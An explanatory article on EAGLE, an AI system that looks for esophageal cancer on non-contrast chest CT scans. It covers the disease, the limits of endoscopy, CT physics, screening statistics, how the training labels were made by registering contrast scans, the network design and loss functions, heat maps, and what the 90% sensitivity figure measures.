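# AI detection of esophageal cancer on chest CT scans taken for other reasons

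## Esophageal cancer and what a chest CT shows of it

In September 2026, DAMO Academy, the research institute of the Chinese company Alibaba, and several hospitals, including Sichuan Cancer Hospital and Sun Yat-sen University Cancer Center, published EAGLE (Esophageal AI-Guided Malignant Lesion Evaluation). This software looks for esophageal cancer on chest CT scans made without contrast dye. Gefen (2026) reported in *AI spots esophageal cancer on CT scans months before diagnosis* that EAGLE found 90% of the cancers in tests at outside hospitals. Many of the scans it could read already exist because patients had them for a cough, pneumonia or a lung cancer check.

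### The disease

The esophagus is a muscular tube, about 25 centimeters long, that carries food from the throat to the stomach. Nearly all esophageal cancers are one of two types. According to *Statistics at a Glance* from SEER, the US cancer registry program, squamous cell carcinoma forms in the thin, flat cells that line the tube, most often in the upper and middle parts, while adenocarcinoma begins in gland cells, usually near the stomach. *Global incidence of esophageal cancer by histological and anatomical subtypes* (Zhong, Huang and colleagues, 2026) attributed 82.6% of the world's cases in 2022 to squamous cell carcinoma and 16.0% to adenocarcinoma.

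The two types are common in different regions. Eastern Asia has the highest age-adjusted rate of squamous cancer, at 7.2 new cases per 100,000 people a year, and Northern America has the lowest, at 0.85. Adenocarcinoma is most common in Northern Europe, at 3.2. Researchers link squamous cancer to tobacco, alcohol, very hot drinks and poor nutrition, and adenocarcinoma to obesity and years of acid reflux. Reflux can change the lining near the stomach into tissue more like that of the intestine, a condition called Barrett's esophagus. EAGLE's developers trained it on patients from two Chinese centers, so it has presumably learned mostly from squamous tumors.

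Both types start at the inner surface of the esophagus and grow outward. The wall consists of a lining with thin supporting tissue beneath it (together, the mucosa), then a looser layer that holds blood and lymph vessels, then muscle. Squamous cancer often begins as high-grade intraepithelial neoplasia, in which severely abnormal cells have not yet broken through the base of the lining. EAGLE is also designed to detect this precancerous lesion, which is dangerous but does not always become cancer. *Liquid Biopsy and Nonendoscopic Biomarkers for Precision Early Detection of Esophageal Cancer* (Han and Liu, 2026) cites a cohort in which 15.5% of people with severe dysplasia or carcinoma in situ, two older names for much the same lesion, developed squamous cancer over a median of 8.5 years, compared with 1.4% of people with mild abnormalities.

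Doctors assign the cancer a stage from 0 to IV, based mainly on how deep the tumor has grown into the wall, whether it has reached lymph nodes, and whether it has spread to distant organs, according to HealthTree's *Esophageal Cancer Staging*. In the United States, SEER reports a five-year survival, corrected for deaths from other causes, of 48.6% for cancer confined to the esophagus, 29.1% for cancer that has reached nearby lymph nodes, and 5.3% for cancer that has spread to distant organs. About 19% of American patients are diagnosed while the tumor is confined to the esophagus, and 39% after it has spread to distant organs.

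Chinese doctors quote a five-year survival above 95% when the lesion is still in the mucosa and a doctor can cut it out through an endoscope, according to *不插管的食管癌筛查，达摩院从一张肺部CT开始*, an article by the reporter 申 on the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn. This is much higher than the American figure. The two are compatible because the American category includes every tumor that has not left the esophagus, even those deep in the muscle, while the Chinese figure covers only tumors in the innermost layer. Much of the benefit of early detection therefore comes from finding the tumor while it is still in that layer, when it is least visible on CT.

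Survival by stage is weak evidence that screening saves lives, because a patient whose tumor is found a year earlier lives a year longer after diagnosis even if treatment changes nothing. Comparing deaths in a randomized trial gives better evidence. Han and Liu cite a large trial of endoscopic screening that randomized communities rather than individuals. In high-risk areas, screening cut deaths from upper digestive tract cancers, including stomach cancer, by 22% over 7.5 years.

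Most patients seek care late because early esophageal cancer causes no symptoms. 申 reports that about 70% of Chinese patients have intermediate or advanced cancer at diagnosis, and that patients usually go from first noticing an odd feeling on swallowing to a liquid diet in only about half a year.

Worldwide, doctors diagnosed about 511,000 new cases of esophageal cancer in 2022, and about 445,000 people died of it. The newest estimates, from *Global cancer statistics 2024* (Sung, Filho and colleagues, 2026), are slightly lower, at 494,000 cases and 442,000 deaths, or roughly nine deaths for every ten diagnoses. China had about 200,000 of the cases and 172,000 of the deaths in 2024, or about 40% of each. 凤凰网科技's *阿里达摩院发布食管癌AI模型* (2026), a Chinese technology outlet's report on the launch of Alibaba DAMO Academy's esophageal cancer model, puts the country's share higher, at about half of the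 world total. Xinhua's *China sees drop in common cancer incidence amid all-round prevention, control efforts* (2026) cites National Cancer Center figures that show China's incidence and mortality rates for the disease both falling by around 4.5% a year. The disease is concentrated in the countryside, above all around the Taihang Mountains in the north and in the Huai River basin.

### Endoscopy and its limits

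Doctors make the definitive diagnosis by endoscopy. A doctor passes a flexible tube with a camera through the mouth and down the esophagus, looks at the lining and takes a tissue sample for a pathologist. Sometimes the doctor can remove an early growth during the procedure. A pooled analysis that Han and Liu cite found that endoscopy detects squamous disease in 94% of people who have it and correctly rules it out in 92% of those who don't.

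China does not have enough endoscopy capacity to screen everyone at high risk. By the official estimate that 申 quotes, more than 100 million people in China are at high enough risk to need screening, and the country performs about 30 million upper endoscopies a year. Even if all of these went to people at high risk, one round of screening would take more than three years and leave no endoscopies for patients with ulcers or bleeding. Training a new endoscopist takes three to five years, each examination takes 20 to 30 minutes, and the regions with the most cancer tend to have the fewest endoscopists.

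Price and fear widen the gap. An ordinary examination costs 200 to 300 yuan in China, and the sedated version, which most people prefer, costs about 1,000. Screening 100 million people once would cost 20 to 30 billion yuan without sedation and 100 billion with it. The tube is about a centimeter thick, and Wang Qifeng, a radiotherapy specialist at Sichuan Cancer Hospital who worked on EAGLE, told 申 that even his parents and relatives are afraid of it.

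Richer countries have a version of the same problem. American patients need sedation for an endoscopy and lose a day of work, according to the Los Angeles Times' *How AI might help researchers make esophageal cancer less deadly*, and the country is short of doctors who can do the procedure. The disease is also rare there, at about four new cases a year per 100,000 people, so examining everyone would produce many normal results for each tumor. Allon Kahn, a gastroenterologist at the Mayo Clinic, told the newspaper that endoscopy catches only 7% of the cancers. *Design and Evaluation of ScanCap* (Hicheri, Azimuddin and colleagues, 2024) notes that screening for Barrett's esophagus requires at least eight tissue samples, costly equipment, and skilled staff in gastroenterology, anesthesiology and pathology, which is more than many hospitals in poorer countries can provide.

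A cheap first test to pick out who should have an endoscopy would ease these problems, even if it were much less accurate than endoscopy. CT is an attractive candidate because the scans are already being taken for other reasons. Chinese hospitals make about 100 million CT scans without contrast dye each year.

### How CT turns X-rays into brightness

In a CT (computed tomography) scanner an X-ray tube circles the patient while detectors on the far side measure how much of the beam gets through. A single measurement gives only the total absorption along one line. From a very large number of such lines, taken at many angles, a computer works out how strongly each small block of tissue absorbs X-rays, and it displays strong absorption as bright and weak absorption as dark. Radiologists express the result on the Hounsfield scale, which compares a tissue's absorption μ with that of water:

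HU = 1,000 × (μ − μ of water) / μ of water

On the Hounsfield scale, water is 0 and air is about −1,000. Fat is near −100, and dense bone can exceed 1,000. Muscle, the wall of the esophagus and most tumors are all a few dozen units above water, so on a scan without contrast dye, a tumor and the healthy tissue next to it can appear the same shade of gray.

Contrast dye makes soft tissues easier to tell apart on CT. The dye contains iodine, which absorbs X-rays strongly. After an injection into a vein, it travels with the blood, so tissue with a rich blood supply brightens more than its surroundings. *Bowel wall thickening at CT*, a guide to reading scans of the intestine, describes the mucosa as the layer that brightens most, sometimes enough to appear as a separate band. If the mucosa of the esophagus brightens in the same way, a scan without dye loses contrast in the layer where cancer begins.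 Doctors still leave the dye out of many chest scans because it requires an injection, some patients react to it, and the lungs show up well enough without it.

Low-dose CT, the kind used to screen for lung cancer, produces grainier images than standard CT. It exposes the patient to less radiation, so fewer X-ray photons reach the detectors, and photon counts fluctuate by chance. An average count of N fluctuates by about √N, a relative error of about 1/√N, so a quarter of the photons gives twice the relative noise. A lung nodule is still easy to see because it is soft tissue surrounded by air and differs from its background by several hundred Hounsfield units. A tumor in the wall of the esophagus may differ from its background by so little that the noise hides it.

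### Why early tumors are hard to see

A chest CT shows the whole course of the esophagus through the chest, according to *Esophageal emergencies*, a review of urgent esophageal conditions. Radiologists mainly look for a thick esophageal wall. In *Machine learning model based on enhanced CT radiomics*, a study of 258 patients scanned before surgery, the radiologists took a wall thickness of about 3 millimeters as normal for a distended esophagus and anything above 5 millimeters as abnormal.

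The images in that study had 512 by 512 pixels across a 350-millimeter field, so each pixel covered about 0.7 millimeters, and the 2-millimeter difference between a normal and an abnormal wall spanned about three pixels. Detail was coarser from head to foot because each image represented a slice 5 millimeters thick. A lesion shorter than that would have blended with the normal tissue above or below it.

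Advanced tumors can thicken the esophageal wall well beyond the 5-millimeter limit. Among the patients with squamous cancer in *Comparative evaluation of imaging methods for prognosis assessment*, the wall averaged 2.0 centimeters at its thickest point before chemotherapy and radiation, four times the limit. An early tumor confined to the mucosa may not thicken the wall measurably, so a reader who relies on that limit will miss such a tumor.

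The normal esophageal wall also varies in thickness on CT. At rest the esophagus is closed, with its walls folded against each other, and the wall of a hollow organ looks thicker when the organ is empty. For the colon, *Bowel wall thickening at CT* gives a normal wall thickness of 1 to 2 millimeters when the organ is full and up to 5 millimeters when it has collapsed. If the esophagus behaves similarly, this variation would be as large as the difference that radiologists are trying to detect. A patch of thick wall on one scan can be a tumor or just a fold.

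The esophagus also moves. It lies against the heart and the great vessels, which push on it with every beat, and breathing and swallowing change its shape. A CT scan captures one moment of this movement. Wang contrasts the esophagus with the pancreas, a solid organ in which even a small growth may leave a sign on the image. Guo Guangyu, an algorithm specialist at DAMO Academy, compared detecting esophageal cancer on CT to looking for a small ball of lint on a wrinkled trouser leg. According to Gefen, EAGLE's developers wrote that the field had long thought such detection impossible.

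Radiologists can miss signs of esophageal cancer because the signs are hard to see or because they are looking for something else. Wang told 申 about patients who could no longer eat and were past cure when they reached him. Hospital records showed a chest CT taken two years earlier for pneumonia, on which the wall of the esophagus was already abnormally thick. The patient had not reported trouble swallowing, and the radiologist had looked at the lungs. Such cases suggest that some tumors leave signs a radiologist could have caught, but Wang already knew where the tumor was, and his account does not establish how many healthy people's scans show similar thickening.

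### Opportunistic screening and the measures of a test

Opportunistic screening means checking a scan taken for one reason for signs of another disease. Arnon Makori, head of imaging at the Israeli hospital group Assuta, gave Gefen the example of low-dose CT for lung cancer, on which a radiologist can also see calcium in the arteries of the heart, loss of bone density and fatty liver. The patient needs no extra scan or radiation. But most people scanned do not have the disease in question, so a good test needs a low false-positive rate.

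Three measures describe how well a test performs. In an example with invented numbers, software reads one scan from each of 1,000 people, 20 of whom have cancer.

| | Cancer | No cancer | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert | 18 | 49 | 67 |
| No alert | 2 | 931 | 933 |
| Total | 20 | 980 | 1,000 |

Sensitivity is the share of people with the disease whom the test flags, here 18 of 20, or 90%. Specificity is the share of people without the disease whom it does not flag, here 931 of 980, or 95%. A patient who is flagged will want to know how likely cancer is. The positive predictive value, the share of flagged people who have the disease, gives that probability. In the table it is 18 of 67, or about 27%, so nearly three in four alerts are false despite the high sensitivity and specificity.

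The reason is the size of the healthy group. A small error rate among 980 people produces more alerts than a high success rate among 20. Han and Liu give the general formula, in which prevalence means the share of all those tested who have the disease:

PPV = sensitivity × prevalence / [sensitivity × prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence)]

With the table's numbers this is 0.018 / (0.018 + 0.049), again about 27%. If 100 of the 1,000 people had cancer, the same software would raise 90 true alerts and 45 false ones, so two thirds of its alerts would be correct. The share of correct alerts depends on how common cancer is in the group tested, even when sensitivity and specificity stay the same. Real screening groups contain far fewer cancers than either example.

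There is also a trade-off between sensitivity and specificity. Software of this kind gives each scan a score, and the developers choose a threshold above which it raises an alert. A lower threshold catches more tumors but frightens more healthy people. Wang said that EAGLE's users can set the threshold to suit the setting: low for people already at high risk, where the main worry is missing a tumor, and higher for everyday hospital scans, where almost nobody has the disease and each false alert takes up a doctor's time and perhaps leads to an endoscopy.

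## How the software was trained and how it reads a scan

### The labeling problem

EAGLE is a neural network, a program whose output depends on a large set of adjustable numbers called weights. Developers train such a program to find tumors by giving it scans on which doctors have already marked the tumor, comparing its marks with the doctors' marks, and adjusting the weights to bring the two closer. For early esophageal cancer on non-contrast CT, there were no marked scans to train on because doctors cannot see the tumors well enough to outline them, 申 reports.

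The developers knew which patients had cancer, and a network can in principle learn from that alone, but a tumor is a tiny part of a scan. The scans used for DAMO Academy's stomach cancer software had on average 512 × 512 × 108 voxels (three-dimensional pixels), or about 28 million, each about 0.75 × 0.75 × 5 millimeters (Yuan, Xia and colleagues, 2023, *Cluster-Induced Mask Transformers for Effective Opportunistic Gastric Cancer Screening*). A flat tumor 1 centimeter long, 1 centimeter wide and 3 millimeters deep would fill about 100 of them. People with and without cancer also differ in age, in weight and perhaps in the scanner their hospital used. With a few thousand patients and only a yes or no for each, the network can easily learn to rely on one of those differences instead of the tumor.

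Two earlier teams built their software without using tumor outlines. Sui, Ma and colleagues (2021), in *Detection of Incidental Esophageal Cancers on Chest CT by Deep Learning*, trained a network to outline the whole esophagus, which doctors can do on a scan without dye. They then measured its thickness and treated unusually thick stretches as suspected tumors. They skipped the top and bottom 2 centimeters, where the esophagus is naturally thicker, and any slice in which air filled more than 20% of the esophagus, because air also makes it measure wider. Lin, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Esophageal cancer detection via non-contrast CT and deep learning*, divided the esophagus into upper, middle and lower parts and measured how much the diameter and wall thickness varied within each. A decision tree, which is a series of yes-or-no tests on such measurements, then classified each part as cancerous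 or not.

Software that goes by wall thickness tends to miss early tumors, as do radiologists who use the same sign. Sui and colleagues tested their software on cancers that radiologists had overlooked, and the 16 it missed were all small. Of the ten cancers that Lin and colleagues' software missed, seven had not grown beyond the muscle layer. Sui and colleagues point out that their software doesn't use the texture of the wall or indirect signs such as blurred fat around the esophagus, enlarged lymph nodes or a widened stretch above the tumor. A network could learn to use texture, but it would need examples of tumor texture, so someone would have to outline the tumors after all.

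### Borrowing the outline from another scan

To outline tumors on non-contrast scans, EAGLE's developers used other examinations of the same patients. According to 申, they used endoscopy and pathology reports to locate each tumor to within about a centimeter. Specialists in esophageal imaging then outlined the tumor on the patient's contrast CT, and software transferred the outline to the non-contrast scan. Two doctors labeled each case separately, and a doctor with eight years of experience reviewed the cases they disagreed on. Yao Jiawen, an algorithm specialist at DAMO Academy, told 凤凰网科技 that this matching let the team train the model on early lesions that the human eye can hardly see.

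The endoscopy report matters even though the contrast scan is clearer. *Esophageal Tumor Segmentation in CT Images using Dilated Dense Attention Unet (DDAUnet)* (Yousefi, Sokooti and colleagues, 2020), a study of patients about to have radiotherapy, explains that doctors have particular trouble deciding where a tumor begins and ends along the esophagus. Doctors therefore combine CT with endoscopy, ultrasound or PET, a scan that shows which tissue takes up a radioactive tracer. Even so, different doctors draw different outlines. Having two doctors label each case reveals some of this disagreement but can't remove an error that both make.

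DAMO Academy had already used the same method for other organs. PANDA, its software for pancreatic cancer, learned from outlines that an experienced radiologist drew on contrast scans, as Cao, Xia and colleagues (2023) describe in *Large-scale pancreatic cancer detection via non-contrast CT and deep learning*. For the stomach, Yuan and colleagues aligned the two scans with the DEEDs program and corrected the misaligned outlines by hand. They call the result "relatively coarse yet highly reliable".

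The alignment step is known as image registration. Even when a technician takes both scans in one session, the patient breathes, swallows and shifts a little in between, so a given piece of the esophagus may lie a few millimeters away in the second scan. Registration software looks for a deformation φ that gives, for each point of the non-contrast scan N, the matching point of the contrast scan C. In its usual form it picks the φ that minimizes

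D(N, C∘φ) + λ R(φ)

Here C∘φ is the contrast scan after warping, D measures how badly it matches the non-contrast scan, and R penalizes implausible warping. λ sets the balance between D and R. Once the software has found φ, it labels a point x of the non-contrast scan as tumor if φ(x) lies inside the doctor's outline.

Registration programs for this task calculate D by comparing edges and local patterns, or by measuring how consistently brightness in one scan predicts brightness in the other. Using only the difference in brightness would cause errors, because dye can raise the brightness of blood in the aorta from about 40 Hounsfield units to well over 100 without the aorta moving. The software would then warp the image to remove a difference unrelated to position.

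A common choice for R adds up the squares of the differences in movement between neighboring points. If the whole chest shifts by 4 millimeters, the penalty is zero because neighboring points move together. If one voxel moves 4 millimeters while the next, 0.75 millimeters away, does not move, the displacement changes by 4/0.75, or about 5.3 millimeters per millimeter, and the squared penalty is about 28. Without such a penalty, the software could match the images very well by rearranging voxels in ways that living tissue cannot move. If the penalty is too large, the software cannot follow a part of the esophagus that moved separately from the spine. Air pockets are harder to match because one may appear in only one of the scans if the patient swallowed between them, and a smooth warp cannot turn a closed tube into an open one.

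An alignment error of a few millimeters hardly matters for a large tumor but can ruin the label of a small one. Suppose the outline covers the full thickness of a wall and registration moves it sideways, across the wall. The standard measure of agreement between two outlines is the Dice coefficient, which is twice the volume they share divided by the sum of their volumes. It is 1 for a perfect match and 0 for no overlap. For a sideways shift it comes to 1 minus the shift divided by the thickness:

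| Shift | Wall 3 mm thick | Wall 5 mm thick | Tumor 20 mm thick |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 mm | 0.67 | 0.80 | 0.95 |
| 2 mm | 0.33 | 0.60 | 0.90 |
| 3 mm | 0 | 0.40 | 0.85 |

If the outline shifts by 3 millimeters on a wall 3 millimeters thick, every voxel labeled as tumor lies outside the tumor, either in the fat around the esophagus or in the channel inside it. Early tumors, which are the most important for EAGLE to find, therefore get the worst labels. Over thousands of patients, errors in random directions partly cancel because the network learns roughly the average position of the outlines, but errors in a consistent direction do not. Registration errors do not affect the diagnosis, which a pathologist confirmed from tissue.

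The paper does not name EAGLE's registration program or report how often doctors had to correct that program's results, so the size of these errors in the training data is unknown.

### The patients in the training set

EAGLE's training set consisted of scans from 6,813 patients at two medical centers in China, according to Gefen, which is large for this kind of software. PANDA's developers trained it on 3,208 patients from one hospital, and AJMC's *AI Model Flags Colorectal Cancer on Routine Noncontrast CT Scans* (2026) reports 2,678 for COCA, a similar model for bowel cancer. Cao and colleagues retrained PANDA on 10%, 25%, 50% and 75% of its data and found that every increase improved its performance, most of all on the harder tasks. EAGLE's larger training set should therefore be an advantage, since flat tumors are hard to find in the esophagus, which moves.

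Gefen does not break the number down into people with cancer, people with precancerous lesions and people with neither. The last group needs as much care as the others, because if someone in it has an undiscovered tumor, the network learns to ignore what it should detect. For PANDA, the developers counted people as healthy only if they were still free of pancreatic disease two years after the scan.

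The two groups should also have similar scans. If most of the cancer patients were scanned at a specialist hospital that used thin slices and most of the healthy people at a checkup center that used thick ones, a network could do very well in training by separating them by slice thickness, without learning anything about cancer. Researchers call this a shortcut. Cao and colleagues say PANDA succeeded at new hospitals partly because its cancer patients and healthy controls had scans of similar slice thickness and radiation dose, and had drunk water beforehand in the same way. EAGLE's tests at hospitals that supplied no training data are the best available check for shortcuts, because a shortcut that works at two centers often fails elsewhere.

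### Making low-dose scans from ordinary ones

Many of the people EAGLE might help have low-dose CTs, but almost no low-dose scans of esophageal cancer patients exist. Guo Guangyu of DAMO Academy explained to 申 that once doctors suspect something, the patient has a standard-dose scan at a hospital. Training on the existing low-dose scans would also have created a shortcut, in which the software treats a grainy image as a sign of health, because nearly all the grainy images would have come from healthy people.

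The team therefore built what 申 calls a "virtual CT machine", which takes a standard scan and produces the image that a lower dose would have given. Because noise grows roughly as one over the square root of the dose, a voxel whose brightness fluctuates by 10 Hounsfield units at the standard dose fluctuates by about 10/√f at a fraction f of that dose. The standard scan already contains some noise, and the simulation only has to supply the rest. Independent sources of noise add as squares, so the missing part is 10 × √(1/f − 1):

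| Dose | Total noise (HU) | Noise to add (HU) |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 10 | 0 |
| One half | 14 | 10 |
| One quarter | 20 | 17 |
| One tenth | 32 | 30 |

Suppose, for illustration, that a tumor is 10 units brighter than the wall around it and that at a tenth of the dose the noise in each voxel is three times that difference. Averaging n voxels with independent noise reduces the noise by a factor of √n, but at a tenth of the dose the software must average ten times as many voxels to reach the same precision. Lower doses should therefore hurt the detection of small tumors most, because a tumor of 100 voxels, unlike a large one, has no extra voxels to average.

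Real CT noise is less uniform than the table suggests. A random error in the measurement along one X-ray path becomes a streak across the image. Paths that cross both shoulders lose the most photons, so the upper esophagus looks noisier than the middle. A realistic simulation converts the image back into path measurements, adds noise to them, and reconstructs the image. 申's description of a virtual machine fits this approach but gives neither the method nor the doses.

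The simulated scan has exactly the same geometry as the original, so the tumor outline carries over without another registration. However, the simulation cannot reproduce the texture that manufacturers' own smoothing software gives low-dose images, and the patients in the simulated scans had already gone to a hospital for cancer. 凤凰网科技 reported no loss of performance on low-dose CT.

PANDA's developers used the same technique for a different gap in their data. Their training scans were abdominal, but they wanted the software to work on chest scans, which often cut off part of the pancreas. So they cut off part of the pancreas at random during training.

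### Stage one: finding the esophagus

Suppose a 60-year-old man has a chest CT for a cough, and a flat tumor of about 100 voxels lies in the middle of his esophagus. EAGLE processes his scan in two stages. *阿里达摩院发布食管癌AI模型DAMO EAGLE* (2026), a report on the launch by the Chinese news outlet 澎湃新闻, describes this design as "locate first, diagnose second".

The first stage is segmentation, which means marking the voxels that belong to an organ or a lesion. A network marks the esophagus, and EAGLE sets aside the heart, lungs, spine and everything else. An esophagus 25 centimeters long and about 2 centimeters across has a volume of roughly 79 cubic centimeters, or 28,000 voxels of the size in Yuan and colleagues' scans. Narrowing a full scan of 28 million voxels to the esophagus therefore raises the man's tumor from one in every 280,000 voxels to one in every 280.

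Reporters have not named the network that EAGLE uses for this. PANDA, the stomach model and Lin and colleagues' system all use nnU-Net, a widely used version of the U-Net design that adjusts its own settings to the data. A U-Net passes small filters over the image, each of which responds to a local pattern such as an edge. It then repeatedly shrinks the result and filters it again, so that each value summarizes a larger area. The second half of the network enlarges the result back to full size in steps, at each step adding the fine detail it had at that size on the way down. The coarse values help to identify a gray blob as the esophagus because it lies between the windpipe and the spine, and the fine values place its edge. PANDA's first stage needs only a rough position, so it runs on a reduced copy of the scan to save time.

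Networks outline the esophagus about as well as people do. Lin and colleagues measured an average Dice coefficient of 0.875 between their network's outlines and the reference outlines. On ten scans that three radiologists also outlined, typical agreement ranged from 0.80 to 0.89 between two radiologists and from 0.76 to 0.88 between the network and a radiologist.

However, an average can hide failures in patients with cancer. A tumor changes the look of the esophagus, so a network trained only on healthy organs might leave out the diseased part. The second stage would then miss it, because it analyzes only what the first stage passes on. PANDA's developers guarded against this by training the first stage to mark the organ and any tumor in it as one object. Yuan and colleagues cut out a box around the stomach with a margin of 32 voxels (about 24 millimeters) on each side and four slices (about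 20 millimeters) above and below. Such a margin protects against small errors and keeps some of the surrounding fat and lymph nodes, which can contain indirect signs of cancer. The size of EAGLE's margin is not public.

Unusual anatomy is a more serious risk. Yousefi and colleagues had to deal with pockets of air, feeding tubes, and hernias in which part of the stomach has slipped up into the chest. In their earlier work on outlining tumors, eight of 85 test scans had a Dice coefficient below 0.5, which they attributed to air and foreign objects that were rare in the training data. They responded by collecting scans from a wider range of patients. Hernias matter especially for adenocarcinomas near the stomach, where the software's first stage has to locate the end of the esophagus.

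### Stage two: searching the wall

The second stage examines the esophagus in full detail. It estimates the probability that the patient has a malignant lesion, outlines the suspected lesion and produces a heat map. DAMO Academy has not described the network in the press, but its earlier models give a good idea of how such a network can work.

PANDA uses a single U-Net, whose second half draws the outline while a separate branch computes the probability. The branch takes the network's internal values at five levels of detail and, for each kind of pattern, keeps only the strongest response anywhere in the region. This step, called global max-pooling, suits small tumors because the maximum stays the same however large the healthy part is. Averaging over the man's 28,000 esophagus voxels would shrink a strong signal from 100 of them to 0.4% of its strength. But one odd voxel can also produce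 a large maximum, so the network has to learn filters that respond weakly to folds, air bubbles and noise.

The network also has to compare each patch of esophageal wall with the rest, because a collapsed stretch can look thick even when it is healthy. *Effective Opportunistic Esophageal Cancer Screening Using Noncontrast CT Imaging* (Yao et al., 2022) describes DAMO's forerunner of EAGLE, which added self-attention to nnU-Net for this reason. Self-attention lets the value at one point depend on values at distant points, and the network learns which of them are relevant. In this model the weighting also depended on position, so the same pattern could count differently near the throat and near the stomach. The model sorted patients into cancer, benign tumor and normal. EAGLE probably inherited some of this design, since Yao Jiawen, who spoke for the EAGLE team, was the paper's corresponding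 author, but no press report confirms that.

Speed is unlikely to be an obstacle. COCA, the bowel cancer model, has a similar joint design and processes a scan in about 30 seconds, according to AJMC.

### Training both tasks at once

Training adjusts the network's weights to reduce the loss, a single number that measures how wrong the network is on a given scan. After each batch of scans, a training program calculates how the loss would change if each weight were slightly larger or smaller, then moves all the weights a little in the direction that lowers it. Press reports on EAGLE don't describe its loss, so the one described below is PANDA's, which is a standard choice.

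PANDA's loss has a part for the outline and a part for the diagnosis:

Loss = L(segmentation) + 0.3 × L(classification)

The segmentation part combines two measures equally. One is 1 minus the Dice coefficient. Let s be the tumor probability that the network gives a voxel, and let g be 1 if the doctors' outline includes that voxel and 0 if it doesn't. Yousefi and colleagues write the coefficient as

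Dice = 2 Σ s g / (Σ s² + Σ g²)

with sums over all voxels. The other measure is cross-entropy, the average over all N voxels of a penalty for confident mistakes:

Cross-entropy = −(1/N) Σ [g ln s + (1 − g) ln(1 − s)]

The example of the man with the cough shows why it helps to use both cross-entropy and Dice. A network that gave every one of his 28,000 voxels a tumor probability of 1% would miss the tumor completely. Yet its cross-entropy would be only 0.026, compared with 0.69 for a network that answers 50% everywhere, because it would be nearly right about 27,900 healthy voxels. Its Dice coefficient would be 0.02, so 1 minus Dice would be 0.98, close to the worst possible value. Dice doesn't count agreement about healthy tissue, so using it in training keeps pushing the network to find the tumor.

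Dice alone has the opposite weakness. In a healthy person g is 0 everywhere, so the coefficient is 0 whether the network marks one voxel with low confidence or a thousand with high confidence. Cross-entropy is higher in the second case, so it trains the network not to mark voxels in healthy people.

For the classification part, PANDA uses a cross-entropy loss calculated for each patient as a whole. If a person has cancer, the loss is −ln 0.9, or 0.11, when the network gives cancer a probability of 90%, and 2.30 when it gives 10%. The factor of 0.3 keeps this part from dominating the training.

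Training both tasks together is particularly useful when outlines are unreliable. If registration shifts a tumor label into the fat, the outline branch trains on an error, but the patient-level label from pathology is still correct. Even a slightly misplaced outline helps the classification branch roughly locate the tumor among thousands of voxels.

The joint design measurably improves detection, but the gain may be modest. The older method trains a network only to mark tumors and raises an alert if the marked volume exceeds a threshold. Yuan and colleagues compared this with a joint version of the same nnU-Net on 100 people with stomach cancer and 148 without. The joint version found one more cancer and raised three fewer false alarms, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Their own more elaborate network did better than both. Cao and colleagues found a clearer advantage for the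 joint design over the volume rule on PANDA's training data, which chance would very rarely produce.

Training can also continue after the first tests. PANDA's developers collected the scans it had misread, trained it further on them, and cut its false positives by more than 80% in a later group of patients. 申 reports that EAGLE also went through rounds of improvement on real hospital data after a large test in early 2024. Scans used to improve the software can't provide a fair test of it, so it matters that the final evaluation used different ones.

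### What the heat map can explain

A doctor who receives an alert for the man with the cough sees a probability, an outline and a colored heat map laid over the scan. 申's article shows such a display for a real early tumor, with the plain scan, the doctors' outline, EAGLE's outline and the heat map side by side. According to Gefen, the heat map shows which areas of the scan contributed to the decision.

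PANDA's heat maps come from a method called Grad-CAM, which researchers also used for an earlier esophageal CT model, according to the review *Future prospects of deep learning in esophageal cancer diagnosis*. Inside the network are many feature maps, each recording how strongly some learned pattern appears at each position. Grad-CAM first works out how much the cancer score would rise if a given pattern were slightly stronger, and uses that as the pattern's weight. It then adds up the feature maps with these weights and keeps the positive values:

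Heat at x = max(0, Σ wₖ Aₖ(x))

where Aₖ is the k-th feature map and wₖ its weight. An area is hot if it strongly shows patterns that raise the score.

A heat map helps catch gross errors. If the hottest area lies on a feeding tube or the edge of the image, the doctor has good reason to distrust the alert, and a developer who sees this in many patients has probably found a shortcut that the software learned. When the map highlights a stretch of esophagus, it also shows the radiologist where to look again.

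The heat map doesn't show why the score is high. A tumor, inflammation, a fold or image noise can each produce a hot patch on the wall, and the patches look much the same. The map also can't show whether the pattern that raised the score is a sign of cancer or merely common among the cancer patients in the training set. A better test is to change the scan and run the software again. If replacing the suspicious patch with normal-looking wall leaves the probability high, the score depended on something else.

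Heat maps are also blurry. The coarsest layer of Yuan and colleagues' network has one value for each block of 32 × 32 voxels in a slice, an area 24 millimeters wide. A map from this layer could not distinguish one side of the esophagus from the other, let alone the mucosa from the muscle. Finer layers give sharper maps but respond to simpler patterns. EAGLE's developers have not published which layer its map comes from.

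The outline is more precise than a heat map, and the developers trained it directly against doctors' labels, which is not done for heat maps. But a correct alert can still come with an incorrect outline. Yuan and colleagues counted a tumor as successfully located if the Dice coefficient was above 0.01, which an outline can reach while barely touching the tumor. This may be good enough for screening, since the doctor who performs the endoscopy will inspect the whole esophagus anyway, but it would not be good enough for planning surgery or radiation.

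### Where the second stage goes wrong

Conditions that resemble cancer on CT are the most likely source of false alarms. Among the 12 that Lin and colleagues analyzed, nine were inflammation of the esophagus and three were small benign growths or patches of misplaced stomach lining. Among the 28 in Sui and colleagues' difficult cases, 14 were leiomyomas, which are benign muscle tumors, 11 were inflammation and three were swollen veins. Both systems relied on the thickness of the esophageal wall, which all of these conditions can increase. EAGLE should have an advantage because its developers trained it to separate benign from malignant lesions. However, it can only learn to recognize benign conditions that appear often enough in its training set, and DAMO Academy has not published a list of them in the press.

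The cause of missed cancers is harder to fix. Lin and colleagues show the scan of a 62-year-old man whose tumor had not grown past the mucosa and lay close to the stomach. They could find no change on the images, and their software missed the tumor. Better labels would not help if the tumor left no trace on the scan. Precancerous lesions are even thinner, and EAGLE finds only about half of them. Some may be invisible even on the contrast CT, in which case the doctors who outlined them would have had only the endoscopist's estimate of their position.

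## What the 90% figure measures

In EAGLE's main external validation, a test on patients from hospitals that supplied no training data, the software flagged 90% of the people who had esophageal cancer. According to Gefen, the test covered about 11,500 patients from eight medical centers, and EAGLE left 98.5% of those without cancer unflagged.

Press reports also give a much larger number, over 80,000 patients, which is the total for all of EAGLE's tests. Their scans came from a dozen centers in Australia, China and the Czech Republic. About a seventh of the patients were in the external validation, and roughly another seventh were in a test on people at health check-ups. Most of the rest presumably came from ordinary hospital practice, where few patients have esophageal cancer, so a test mainly measures false alarms.

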